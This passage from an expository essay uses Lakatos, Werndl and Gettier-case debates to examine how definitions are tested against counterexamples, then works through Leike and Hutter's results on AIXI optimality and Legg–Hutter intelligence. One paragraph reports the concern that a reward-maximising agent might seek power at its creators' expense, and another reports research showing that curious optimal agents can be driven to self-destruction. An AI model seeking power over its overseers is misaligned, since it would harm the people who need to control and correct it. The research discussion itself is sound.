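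*Monster-adjustment* keeps both the case and the theorem by describing the case differently. Kepler's "urchin" is a spiky solid with twelve five-pointed stars for faces, and its total is 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. If every visible triangle is counted as a face instead, the total is 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Both counts are correct for their descriptions, but the pupil's only reason for preferring the triangles is that they save the formula. The mouse facing a black hole raised a similar problem, since its score depended on how the modeller described the outcomes.

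Lakatos favours *lemma-incorporation*. When a counterexample turns up, the mathematician looks for a lemma, a statement the proof relies on, that is false of the counterexample and makes that lemma a condition of the theorem. The picture frame fails step 1 because it can't be stretched flat after a face is removed. The theorem therefore applies only to "simple" polyhedra, which can be stretched this way. This condition also excludes the hollow cube, the joined pyramids and the urchin, although nobody wrote it with them in mind. The cube on a cube passes step 1 but fails step 2, because drawing one diagonal across its ring-shaped face does not divide the face in two. The theorem needs a second condition, that every diagonal divides its face in two. The philosopher Gregory Currie describes the pattern this way: the conjecture that every P is Q becomes the theorem that every P′ is Q, where P′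 combines the premises of the proof.

Even this method requires judgment. In Lakatos's dialogue, a pupil offers a cylinder, which has three faces, two circular edges and no corners, so its total is 1. It can be stretched flat once its base is removed, and the lemma that every diagonal divides its face is true of it only because it has no diagonals. The pupil who had mocked monster-barring now calls the cylinder a joke, then insists that the lemma had always included a hidden clause requiring at least one diagonal, and the others tease him for it.

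Monster-barring can be honest. Late in Lakatos's dialogue, a pupil points out that the monster-barrers had kept to the old concept. Before the dispute, people who spoke of polyhedra meant simple ones. The critics had stretched the word to cover nested cubes and picture frames, then faulted the theorem for not covering them. Lakatos still sides with the critics, because the stretching led mathematicians to discover which properties the formula depends on.

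### Definitions that come from a proof

Lakatos calls a concept like "simple polyhedron with undivided faces ruled out" *proof-generated*. Mathematicians adopt it because a proof requires it, whether or not it matches anyone's earlier idea. The new concept excludes some things that people had called polyhedra and includes others that nobody had, such as a globe with a political map on it. If countries are faces and borders are edges, Cauchy's proof works for the globe, provided that no country surrounds another as Italy surrounds San Marino.

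Another of his examples is Cauchy's 1821 statement that when continuous functions converge to a limit, the limit is continuous too. The functions x, x², x³ and so on are all continuous for x from 0 to 1. But as n grows, xⁿ tends to 0 for every x below 1 and stays at 1 when x is 1, so the limit jumps at x = 1.

The natural proof of Cauchy's claim shows where this goes wrong. To show that the limit f has nearly the same value at two neighbouring points x and y, one goes by way of some function fₙ in the sequence:

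|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |f(x) − fₙ(x)| + |fₙ(x) − fₙ(y)| + |fₙ(y) − f(y)|.

The middle term is small because fₙ is continuous. For the outer terms to be small, the same fₙ must be close to the limit at x and at every nearby y. In the example, xⁿ first falls below 0.1 at n = 22 when x is 0.9, at n = 230 when x is 0.99, and at n = 2,302 when x is 0.999. No single n is large enough for every point below 1. The proof becomes valid if we add the missing condition, *uniform convergence*, which requires that for any margin of error, there is a stage after which all the functions are within that margin of the limit at every point.

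Few people would have chosen uniform convergence as the plain meaning of "these functions approach a limit". Mathematicians adopted it because it made the proof work, and Lakatos wrote that whether a similar definition is intuitive is "not at all interesting".

Cauchy's response to his critics shows that it can be hard to tell monster-barring from a defence of the original meaning. The *Cauchy sum theorem* entry on nLab, an online mathematics wiki, reports that he denied their examples were counterexamples because he thought the series in them did not converge everywhere. Lakatos argued that Cauchy conceived of the number line differently, so that "converges everywhere" meant something close to uniform convergence. If Lakatos is right, the theorem was true as Cauchy intended it.

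The effort to make calculus rigorous also produced the functions that the mathematician Henri Poincaré called monsters. *Mathematical Monsters* (Aberdein, 2019) explains that mathematicians had assumed a continuous curve could lack a slope only at isolated points, such as sharp corners. Once they had exact definitions of "continuous" and "slope", they found continuous curves that have no slope anywhere. Poincaré complained that people now invented functions only to show flaws in their predecessors' reasoning. But he also noted that, from the point of view of logic, the strange functions are the general case and the familiar ones are a small special case.

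A case may therefore look like a monster only because people have studied a narrow range of examples. Lhuilier's hollow cube, for instance, was in a mineral collection. Aberdein similarly argues that a mathematical object is a monster because it conflicts with its discoverers' intuitions, which depend on the period they live in. Powerful future agents may well be unlike any agent that people are used to, so unfamiliarity is a poor reason for dismissing a case in agent theory.

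Lakatos's preference for proof-generated definitions is harder to apply to agent theory. He was content for the old idea of a polyhedron to disappear, but a researcher who replaced the idea of pursuing a goal with whatever condition makes a theorem true would be open to Strawson's objection that they had changed the subject.

### Other reasons for adopting a definition

Lakatos sometimes wrote as if proofs should generate all definitions in mature mathematics. In *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, Werndl (2009) tested this idea on ergodic theory, the study of how systems that change by a fixed rule behave in the long run. Werndl looked at the reasons mathematicians gave in papers and textbooks for the field's definitions of randomness, and found that a proof had generated only one of the main ones. The others had different justifications, which Werndl considers just as reasonable.

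A definition may capture *a valuable informal idea about the world*. For example, Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy matches the idea that a random system keeps producing new information. Suppose an instrument divides the possible states of a system into finitely many boxes and reports, at each step, which box the system is in. A report carries no information if earlier reports make it certain. The entropy is the highest average information per step that any such instrument could provide. Tossing a fair coin gives 1 bit per step, rolling a fair die gives about 2.6, and a perfectly regular clock gives 0.

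The same definition of entropy is also Werndl's only proof-generated case. Mathematicians suspected that two systems could have the same spectrum, a standard summary of their behaviour, without being equivalent. Equivalent systems must have equal entropy, and the coin and the die have the same kind of spectrum but different entropies, so the suspicion was right. One definition can therefore have two independent justifications.

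Or mathematicians may want the definition that matches *a condition they already care about*. A system is ergodic if its states don't split into two parts of non-zero size that never mix. In 1932 Eberhard Hopf asked when two copies of a system, running side by side, are ergodic as a pair. They are ergodic exactly when the system has a property called weak mixing. For example, a point that keeps jumping round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn visits all parts of the circle evenly, so this system is ergodic. But two such points always stay the same distance apart, so the pair is not ergodic and the system is not weakly mixing.

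Finally, a definition may *remove redundancy* from an older one. Donald Ornstein wanted to define systems that run in continuous time but are as random as repeated throws of a die. The obvious definition requires that snapshots of the system taken at any fixed interval behave like throws of a die. Ornstein proved that if snapshots taken one unit of time apart behave this way, snapshots at every other interval do too, so the shorter definition includes only the one-unit requirement.

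These justifications leave a definition open to different objections. Entropy is meant to capture an informal idea of randomness, so a system that everyone considers random but that has zero entropy would count against it. Ornstein's shorter definition only has to match the longer one, so finding it an odd picture of randomness is not an objection. A counterexample would have to be a system that passes at one interval and fails at another, and Ornstein proved that none exists.

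Werndl found philosophers making the opposite mistake. Ornstein had also restated an older definition of dice-like systems in terms of boxes, and Robert Batterman and Lawrence Sklar tried to explain every part of the new version as a feature of randomness. Werndl argues that one clause doesn't describe any feature of randomness and is there only to make the two versions equivalent.

### When a theory may overrule a verdict

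The measure of goal-directedness that MacDermott and colleagues proposed is meant to capture an informal idea, as entropy is, so people's verdicts about cases count for or against it. Philosophers disagree about how much a single verdict is worth. Their favourite example is Edmund Gettier's 1963 counterexample to the old theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Smith has excellent evidence that his colleague Jones owns a Ford. He concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a hired car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but most philosophers judge that it isn't knowledge.

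Most of them also took this *Gettier case* to have finished off the theory. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, points out that ethicists are less hasty. Utilitarianism often recommends actions that seem wrong, but few people treat one such case as fatal to it. Intuitions are sometimes plainly false, after all. In experiments, people have judged that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is by itself. So Weatherson proposes to judge a philosophical theory by four tests:

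- **Fit with cases.** Every counterexample counts against a theory, and a theory that contradicts nearly all intuitions is false. But strong intuitions count for more than weak ones, and many people give less weight to cases that are obscure or fantastic. The damage is also smaller if the theory's defenders can explain why people have the mistaken intuition.
- **Acceptable consequences.** Prospect theory describes how people really choose, so as a definition of a good decision it would agree with many intuitions. But it makes the best choice depend on which outcome the chooser happens to regard as neutral, so describing the same choice differently can change the answer. Weatherson considers this unacceptable, however well the theory fits the cases.
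- **Theoretical significance.** The concept should matter in a wider theory. People once counted whales as fish because they live in water, and stopped when it turned out that this was not the most important thing that fish have in common.
- **Simplicity.** Gilbert Ryle thought that scratching one's head is neither voluntary nor involuntary, since it would be odd to call it either. Paul Grice explained that the remark would be odd because there is rarely any point in making it. This allowed him to keep a simple account on which the action is voluntary.

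The justified-true-belief theory does badly on the first test, but Weatherson argues that it does better than its rivals on the other three. It might therefore be correct despite Gettier's counterexamples, though Weatherson calls this possible rather than likely.

Weatherson uses David Lewis's theory of meaning to answer the objection that anyone who says that Smith knows has just given the word "know" a new meaning. On Lewis's theory, a word refers to the property that best combines fitting the way people use the word with being *natural*, meaning that it marks a real division among things. For example, when the ancients said that whales were fish, they were using the same concept we do and said something false.

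This test relies heavily on naturalness, and Weatherson gives no way to measure it. Naturalness also helps only if a natural property lies close to a word's ordinary use, and nobody yet knows whether one does for "agent". If none does, a researcher who overrules the verdicts on bottle caps and livers to get a simpler definition may be describing something of no particular interest.

### What one Gettier case can show

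Mizrahi argues in *Don't Believe the Hype* that no counterexample of this kind can refute a theory by itself. If knowledge were justified true belief, Smith would know, but he doesn't, so the theory is false. Mizrahi says this argument leaves out the assumption that judging imagined cases by intuition is a good way to learn about knowledge. Once that assumption is included, the argument shows only that either the theory or the assumption is false.

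Opponents of Copernicus made this mistake when they argued that if the earth moved round the sun, the stars should appear to shift during the year, and no one could see a shift. Copernicus was right, but his opponents had wrongly assumed that the stars were close enough for the shift to be visible to the naked eye. Galileo, by contrast, persuaded his contemporaries that his telescope could be trusted before they accepted what it showed about the planets. Mizrahi holds that nobody has made a comparable case for trusting intuition.

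Mizrahi's account of the logic is not quite right. If Smith does not know, the theory is false, however unreliable intuition may be in general. The assumption about intuition matters only as a reason for believing that Smith does not know. We must therefore reject either the theory or this verdict. A critic needs to show only that this verdict is more credible than this theory, not that we must always reject theories that conflict with intuitions, as Mizrahi demands.

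Those who think Gettier's case meets that standard have good reasons. The theory is that *all* justified true beliefs are knowledge, so one genuine exception refutes it. The case is also realistic, since people are right by luck every day. Anyone can make more cases like it by starting with a justified false belief and inferring from it something that happens to be true, and a defender must explain them all away. Even Lewis, who held that philosophical theories are hardly ever refuted conclusively, allowed that Gettier might have done it. Kripke asked what evidence could ultimately be more conclusive than intuition. Mizrahi correctly answers that the best available method may still be a bad one, but this applies just as much to the intuitions that first made the theory attractive.

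Weatherson reports an argument from the philosopher Peter Klein that may be the best of all. Gettier's case shows that the old theory groups beliefs whose justification is connected with their truth together with beliefs that are justified and true only by coincidence, although the two kinds have little in common. So the theory does badly on naturalness too, which was supposed to be its strength. Weatherson finds this argument compelling at first sight and adds that few of the other counterexamples in the literature on knowledge could support a similar one.

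Klein's argument is useful for comparing counterexamples in agent theory. The liver that "optimises" its owner's bank balance shows that the definition lumps together things that steer towards a result and things whose absence would merely prevent it. That is a serious fault even for someone who distrusts intuitions about livers. The mouse that always flees from cheese is less damaging, because it and the mouse that always eats the cheese are both perfectly predictable. The measure therefore seems to pick out a single property, though it is unclear whether that property deserves the name "goal-directedness".

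### Principled and ad hoc exclusions

Researchers may have good reasons to exclude a case. An exclusion is ad hoc when the only reason for it is that the case is a counterexample. The ban on cavities was introduced to exclude the hollow cube and doesn't help with the next counterexample. The condition that a polyhedron can be stretched flat came from a step in the proof, so there was a reason for it before anyone tested the theorem on a picture frame. It also correctly classified cases that nobody had used to formulate it, including the globe.

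The repair that allows only positive changes of scale, which would let the fleeing mouse have a negative score, passes this test because the reason for it has nothing to do with that mouse. The proposal to set livers aside as "downstream from an optimiser" did worse, because it failed on the first new case Filan tried.

An exclusion must also leave counterexamples possible. Someone who defines a polyhedron as whatever obeys Euler's formula can never find a counterexample to the formula. The same is true of someone who says "that's not a real agent" whenever a definition of agency misclassifies a system.

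Whether an exclusion is principled can change over time. The redefinition of a polyhedron as a surface was first meant to exclude the hollow cube. Mathematicians later developed a theory of surfaces into which Cauchy's proof fits naturally, and Lakatos notes that the monster-barrer's definition then became a proof-generated one. There was now a good reason for the same wording.

### Which of these tests a machine could run

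Researchers have built computer models of Lakatos's dialogue, and parts of it are easy to mechanise. Given a list of a solid's corners, edges and faces, a program can calculate V − E + F and check whether the solid is simple. If a proof is written in a formal language, a proof checker can delete a condition and test whether the proof still works. This would reveal if the proof never used a condition such as convexity, but it would not show that the theorem needs a condition, because a different proof might do without it.

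Two of Werndl's justifications also depend on proof. A program can search for and check proofs that a shorter definition is equivalent to a longer one, or that a definition matches a given condition. But no program can correctly decide equivalence for every pair of definitions in a language rich enough for ordinary mathematics. And no proof can establish that an informal idea was worth capturing, or that a definition captures it.

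A machine could carry out some part of each of Weatherson's tests:

- For fit with cases, it can add up agreements and disagreements, weighted by the strength of each verdict. The verdicts and the weights have to come from somewhere else.
- For consequences, it can derive them. It could find two descriptions of one choice for which prospect theory recommends different actions, but somebody has to decide that this is intolerable in a definition of a good decision.
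- For theoretical significance, it can count the theorems in which a concept appears. The count depends on which theorems people have chosen to prove.
- For simplicity, it can measure the length of a definition in a given language. In a language with a single word for "justified true belief", the old theory of knowledge is one word long, and a rival can be made just as short by giving it a word of its own. Weatherson relies on naturalness to choose the vocabulary, and the same difficulty returns with "unnatural" Turing machines in the theory of AIXI.

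Weatherson also doesn't specify how to weigh the tests against each other. A program would need such a weighting to determine how many misjudged cases to accept in exchange for a simpler definition.

A program could look for ad hoc repairs with a method statisticians use to check models. It would set aside some cases, let a researcher repair the definition using the rest, and compare the repaired definition with the verdicts on the cases set aside. A clause that merely lists known exceptions would do no better on those cases than the old definition did. The comparison is simple arithmetic, but it requires a verdict on every case set aside, and those verdicts must not come from the definition under test.

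## A worked case: definitions of optimality and intelligence for AIXI

Legg and Hutter's early critics could not point to a concrete flaw in their definition of intelligence, but Hutter later helped find several. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that an agent that does nothing meets one standard definition of optimality, and that it has almost the highest possible intelligence when certain Turing machines are used to measure it. Since these results are theorems, the only remaining question is whether the machines in the proofs are too contrived to count as counterexamples.

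### The definitions

At each step t, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. A *policy* π is a rule that picks the next action based on the history, which is the record of all past actions, observations and rewards. An *environment* ν is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given the history and the latest action.

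Rewards at different times may count differently, so step t has a weight γₜ, and these weights have a finite sum. The *value* of π in ν is the expected weighted average of the rewards:

V(π, ν) = E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + …] / (γ₁ + γ₂ + …).

If the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the value is ½ in an environment that gives a reward of 1 at the first step and 0 at every later step.

The agent does not know which environment it is in, so AIXI plans with a *universal mixture* of all computable environments:

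ξ = Σ w(ν) ν.

Every environment ν has a positive weight w(ν), and the weights add up to at most 1. The usual choice is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on the chosen universal Turing machine. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024. Calling these environments "computable" is slightly loose, since the class includes every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below.

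*AIXI* is the policy with the highest value in ξ after every history. If two actions tie, it may take either. This defines a family of agents, one for each choice of weights.

The *Legg–Hutter intelligence* of a policy is its average value across all computable environments, with the same kind of weights:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ).

AIXI therefore has the highest possible intelligence by definition, as long as the agent and the measure use the same weights. An example with two environments shows why the weights need to match. Suppose the agent's first move determines all its rewards. In one environment, with weight 0.6, going left earns 1 forever and going right earns 0. In the other, with weight 0.4, these rewards are reversed. A policy that goes left first scores 0.6 and one that goes right first scores 0.4, but swapping the weights reverses the ranking.

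*Pareto optimality* does not use weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. Because every weight is positive, a policy that did at least as well as AIXI everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher weighted average. That is impossible, since AIXI has the highest weighted average of any policy.

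### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter showed that Hutter's theorem is no distinction, because every other policy is Pareto optimal too. Take the policy of doing nothing, and suppose that some rival does at least as well in every environment and better in one. This leads to a contradiction:

1. The two policies must act differently after some history that both can reach, at a time when later rewards still count. Otherwise they would have the same value everywhere. Call the first such history h.
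2. Let μ be the environment that plays out the observations and rewards in h, whatever the agent does. If the agent's next action is to do nothing, μ pays 1 at every step from then on. If it is anything else, μ pays 0 forever.
3. Both policies earn the same rewards during h. Afterwards the idle policy always earns 1 and the rival always earns 0, so the rival does worse in μ.

The rival therefore does worse in at least one environment. The same argument applies to any policy π, with the action π takes after h in place of doing nothing. Leike and Hutter call environments like μ the policy's "buddies". These environments are computable even if the policy is not, because a program for μ only has to store one finite history and one action. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike extended the proof to policies that choose actions at random, by having μ reward an action that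 π takes with a higher probability than the rival does.

A defender could call μ a monster, since few real environments reward an agent forever for one button press. But a restriction to finite-state environments would not exclude μ, which needs only finitely many internal states. A restriction to realistic environments would give up the claim to cover every computable environment, and that claim was the reason for proposing AIXI.

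### A prior that makes AIXI obey

The definition of intelligence does use weights, and a proof that AIXI can behave absurdly has to manipulate them. Leike and Hutter's main tool is the *dogmatic prior*, which can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. They call an endless run of zero rewards "hell" and an endless run of rewards of 1 "heaven". To make AIXI do nothing:

1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and a small number ε, here 0.1.
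2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent does nothing. The first time the agent does anything else, ν sends it to hell.
3. Form the new mixture ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, which is 0.5ν + 0.05ξ.

The new mixture satisfies the definition. Every computable environment still has a positive weight because it has one in ξ, and the weights sum to at most 0.55. The environment ν belongs to the class because a program can approximate ξ from below and check whether the agent has disobeyed.

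An AIXI that uses ξ′ starts with odds of ten to one in favour of ν, so it gives ν a probability of 1/1.1, or about 0.909, and ξ a probability of 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091. As long as it does nothing, ν and ξ predict exactly the same observations and rewards, so no experience can change these odds.

Suppose it considers pressing a button. If ν is right, the value of everything that follows is 0. If ξ is right, the value is at most 1. The expected value of disobeying is therefore at most

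0.909 × 0 + 0.091 × 1 = 0.091.

The value of obeying is the same under ν and ξ. If it is more than 0.1, obeying is better, even under the most favourable assumptions about the button. So AIXI will disobey only if it expects almost no value from doing nothing.

AIXI makes no mistake in this calculation, since the expected loss from exploring is always too high. It also keeps learning in one sense, because its predictions about the results of its own policy converge to the truth, but it never learns what the button would have done.

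A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI follow bad policies other than doing nothing. For example, in a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right. The average reward is then 1/3, although guessing at random would get 1/2. If AIXI maximizes only its next reward, however, it succeeds at prediction, because the threat of hell later has no effect on it.

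Leike and Hutter's construction includes the mixture ξ among the possible environments. In his thesis, Leike adapted the proof to classes that do not contain their own mixture by pairing each environment with a copy that has a hell attached.

### How the machine changes intelligence scores

The dogmatic prior leads to an AIXI with almost no intelligence. No policy scores exactly 0, because the environment that always gives reward 1 has positive weight. The lowest-scoring policy is that of a variant of AIXI that minimises its expected reward. This full policy is incomputable, but a finite table can list its actions for the first k steps. If k is large enough that later rewards hardly count, any policy that follows the table for those steps scores almost as low, whatever it does afterwards.

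We can now build a dogmatic prior around the table. The table's policy has a positive expected value after each of the finitely many histories of up to k steps, so some positive ε is smaller than all these values. An AIXI with this prior follows the table for k steps. It meets the definition of AIXI, but its intelligence is close to the minimum when measured with the original weights.

The same argument can make an agent that does nothing look intelligent. If AIXI's prior makes it do nothing for the first k steps, an agent that does nothing forever differs from AIXI only after step k, when the rewards hardly count. Its score is therefore close to AIXI's, which is the maximum for a measure that uses the same prior. This maximum need not be close to 1, because the dogmatic prior makes doing nothing the best choice without making its expected reward high.

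A simpler construction gives an idle agent a score near 1. Suppose an ordinary AIXI begins by pressing a button. In a new environment, that first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. If this environment has a weight of 0.9 and the ordinary mixture has 0.1, AIXI scores at most 0.1 and the agent that does nothing scores at least 0.9. With weights of 0.999 and 0.001, every policy scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, so its measured intelligence depends almost entirely on its first action.

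Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* makes every policy optimal if AIXI's lifetime is a fixed number of steps, m. Suppose the agent has two buttons. The prior is defined by a machine that reads m extra bits at the start of each program and uses them to decide at which steps to swap the buttons. For every program in which pressing left is rewarded at a given step, there is an equally long one in which pressing right is rewarded. The mixture therefore predicts the same rewards whatever the agent does, so all its choices tie. The result no longer holds if the lifetime is extended without changing the machine.

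### What is wrong with each notion of optimality

Leike and Hutter went through the definitions of optimality that people had proposed for AIXI and found a problem with nearly all of them:

| Notion | What it requires | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal in the true environment | The highest value in the actual environment | Impossible without knowing the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Trivial, because every policy has it |
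| Balanced Pareto optimality | The highest Legg–Hutter intelligence | Depends on the Turing machine |
| Self-optimising | Value approaches the best possible in every environment of a class | Inapplicable, because no policy achieves this for all computable environments |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap to the best possible value shrinks to zero | Impossible for the deterministic policies that Leike and Hutter consider |
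| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average of this gap over time shrinks to zero | Possible, but AIXI does not have it |

These objections depend on different verdicts. Anyone who objects that a notion is trivial must hold that some policies are not optimal. Objecting that a notion is impossible requires holding that some policy should count as optimal, but someone who wants an ideal that no agent can reach may accept an impossible notion. Dependence on the machine is a fault only if optimality and intelligence should not depend on it.

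Leike's thesis adds *sublinear regret*, which requires that the total reward an agent loses, compared with the best policy in hindsight, grows more slowly than time. No agent can achieve this in every environment, because some environments contain traps. An agent that has to explore may enter one and lose rewards it can never recover. Leike proved that asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret if the environment always allows recovery and the weights γₜ meet some minor conditions. Lakatos would have approved of restricting the environments this way, because the proof needs it. But the restriction excludes every environment where an agent can make an irreversible mistake, and people worry most about powerful agents in those environments.

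### Are the machines monsters?

Everybody agrees that an agent that does nothing is not intelligent, but people disagree about which definition this counts against. If the machine is left unspecified, Legg–Hutter intelligence is like the definition of G with a loose variable, under which 5 both was and was not G. The idle agent scores at least 0.9 on one machine and at most 0.1 on another, which sends it to hell for its first action. This is the kind of pair one looks for when using Padoa's method, and it shows that the definition does not fix the scores. Once someone names a machine, the definition is complete, and the idle agent may well score badly on that machine.

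Leike and Hutter agree that their machines should count as unnatural. If the absurd results were the only reason to exclude these machines, the exclusion would be monster-barring. Legg and Hutter also wanted their definition to be objective, so they cannot just pick a machine they like. They need an independent account of which machines are natural.

The choice of machine causes much less trouble in the theory of prediction. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that any two universal machines assign every string probabilities that differ by at most a constant factor. Theorists therefore prove only results that hold for every universal machine, and the paper counts only such results as predictions of its theory. A predictor with a bad prior makes more mistakes at first, but its predictions don't affect the data, which eventually correct it, whereas AIXI's actions determine which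 data it gets, so a bad prior can prevent the observations that would correct it.

If we did the same for intelligence and kept only the comparisons that hold on every machine, none would be left. For any two policies that differ in a way that affects their rewards, the proof about Pareto optimality supplies an environment μ in which one of them, π, does better than the other. π scores higher on a machine that gives μ nearly all the weight, but lower on one that gives nearly all the weight to an environment favouring the other policy. To rank higher on every machine, a policy would have to do at least as well as the other in every environment. The theorem rules this out, which is why Pareto optimality is trivial and why intelligence scores depend on the machine.

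### Attempts to define a natural machine

One proposal is to measure how easily machines can imitate each other. A *compiler* is code that lets one machine run another machine's programs. Hutter suggested in 2005 that a natural machine should have a short compiler on some reference machine, and one could also require a short compiler in the other direction. This should exclude machines on which bizarre environments have very short programs.

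Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the lengths of the compilers for their machines. For the indifference prior, running ordinary programs on the bad machine takes up to m extra bits, where m is the agent's lifetime in steps. With a lifetime of a million steps, the bound is a million bits, and a limit on compiler length would easily exclude the machine. But for the dogmatic prior the bound is −log₂ ε, rounded up, which is only 4 bits when ε is 0.1. In the other direction, the compiler has to include descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε. The policy "do nothing" and the number 0.1 both have short descriptions, so a test strict enough to exclude the dogmatic prior's machine would probably exclude many harmless ones too.

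Leike and Hutter's more basic objection is that somebody still has to choose the reference machine. If that machine is dogmatic, an ordinary one might be the outlier.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to do without a reference machine. Müller's example uses a string s of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, the probability that a random program prints s is about 2^(−1,000,000). A modified machine prints s if the program begins with 0, and otherwise drops the initial 1 and runs the rest on the ordinary machine. It is still universal, but the probability of s is more than ½. The modified machine can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, but the ordinary one needs all of s to imitate the modified one. Müller therefore proposed that unnatural machines are those that are hard to imitate.

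To turn this into a number, we could feed random bits to a universal machine. After each bit, it handles the rest of the input as some machine would, perhaps a different one, which produces a random walk among universal machines. If the walk settled into a *stationary distribution*, with each machine having a fixed long-run share of the time, that share would measure how natural the machine is.

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. The proof uses a series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits, then turns into an ordinary machine if they are all 0 and into Mᵢ₊₁ otherwise. The probability of moving to the next machine in the series is ½ at M₁, ¾ at M₂ and ⅞ at M₃, so the probability of never leaving the series is ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 0.289. Because a walk that starts at M₁ has at least this chance of never returning, it cannot settle into a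 stationary distribution.

Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, but choosing a set brings back the original problem. If someone relabels the outputs of every machine in the set, for example by swapping all the zeros and ones, the machines imitate each other exactly as before, so the relabelled set works equally well. If a set already contains all its relabelled versions, infinitely many strings must have equal probability, which is possible only if they all have probability zero. Müller compares this to describing a gas, where one can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and nothing in the gas makes either order correct.

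Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. The theorems cover only Müller's own random walk, and the general conclusion rests on an argument from relabelling. That argument is persuasive against the hope of finding a single natural machine by mathematics alone, but it does not show that all machines are equally reasonable. Someone could still exclude the worst ones on non-mathematical grounds, such as which computers are easy to build, though that would be a judgment about what the measure is for.

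Averaging over all universal machines amounts to choosing another machine. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) studies a predictor that averages in this way, using a "hyperprior" that gives every universal machine a weight. Young proves that the possible averages are exactly the priors that single universal machines already provide, so the choice of machine becomes a choice of hyperprior. Young regards this as a partial answer to the question of natural machines, because it shows that averaging with arbitrary weights cannot produce a special class of them.

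Young's predictor can also learn from a set of examples, which shifts weight towards the machines that predicted them well. Its average excess error shrinks to zero as the set grows. Data could also weaken a dogmatic prior if they included cases in which an agent disobeyed and still got rewards, because the environment ν gives such cases zero probability. But another prior could predict hell only for disobedience after the data end, so the data would not weaken it.

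### What later researchers did with the definitions

Weak asymptotic optimality is the only one of the six notions in Leike and Hutter's table that is both possible and non-trivial. Researchers soon found more agents that are optimal in the long run. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. Unlike AIXI, it keeps trying policies that look bad under its prior.

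Leike and Hutter had already doubted that this kind of optimality was worth having. An agent can achieve it by entering a trap where rewards are always low, because no policy can do better once inside. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) supported this doubt with theorems. Unless the environment guarantees near-maximal rewards forever, an asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything infinitely often. Every conceivable event must then either happen eventually or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which the paper calls incapacitated.

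This is a stronger counterexample than the dogmatic prior because it does not depend on an odd machine. The formal finding applies to every known agent of this kind, and few people would call an agent optimal if it was bound to destroy itself out of curiosity. The other possibility is less clearly bad. The paper notes that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated just because it cannot destroy itself.

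The older definitions are still in use. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) still describes AIXI as Pareto optimal and self-optimising, in Hutter's original sense. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is an agent that does nothing, and AIXI is not self-optimising in the class of all computable environments. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, keep AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence and the Legg–Hutter score as its measure. They claim only that no agent does better on average under the chosen prior. This is true by definition, so none of Leike and Hutter's results contradict it. They concede that the choice of universal Turing machine may matter in practice, and suggest training an approximate version on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

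Other researchers have kept the basic definition of AIXI and changed its parts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the sum of rewards with a utility function that can assign a number to any whole history. One of their reasons is that a reward-maximising agent might seek power at its creators' expense. They acknowledge that objective guarantees of optimality are hard to prove for such general agents and don't offer one.

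Wyeth and Hutter's wider definition also has a counterexample. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t. Pressing one step later always earns more, but never pressing earns nothing, so no policy is optimal. They exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be *continuous*, which means roughly that a long enough beginning of a history nearly determines its utility. This exclusion is principled because their proof that an optimal policy exists relies on continuity.

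*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) changes what counts as an optimal action. AIXI treats its own policy as something outside the world it predicts. The paper's agents also predict their own actions, and can treat a choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two identical agents must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard game theory recommends defecting, but the paper's agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. The paper changes the definition because an agent among other agents has to predict agents that are predicting it.

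Critics of the intelligence measure have mostly objected to its weights in general, without relying on strange machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that any such weighting assumes one can compare performance in different environments and add it up into a single score. Someone who denies that assumption would reject the measure even if everyone agreed on a natural machine.

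*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies how much energy intelligence requires, starts from the Legg–Hutter measure but replaces it with a finite list of tasks because the measure can't be computed in practice. Each task has a weight and a performance score between 0 and 1. An idle agent can still get a high score if the chosen tasks reward idleness, but anyone can read the list and object to the choice of tasks.

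## Whether machines can judge faithfulness

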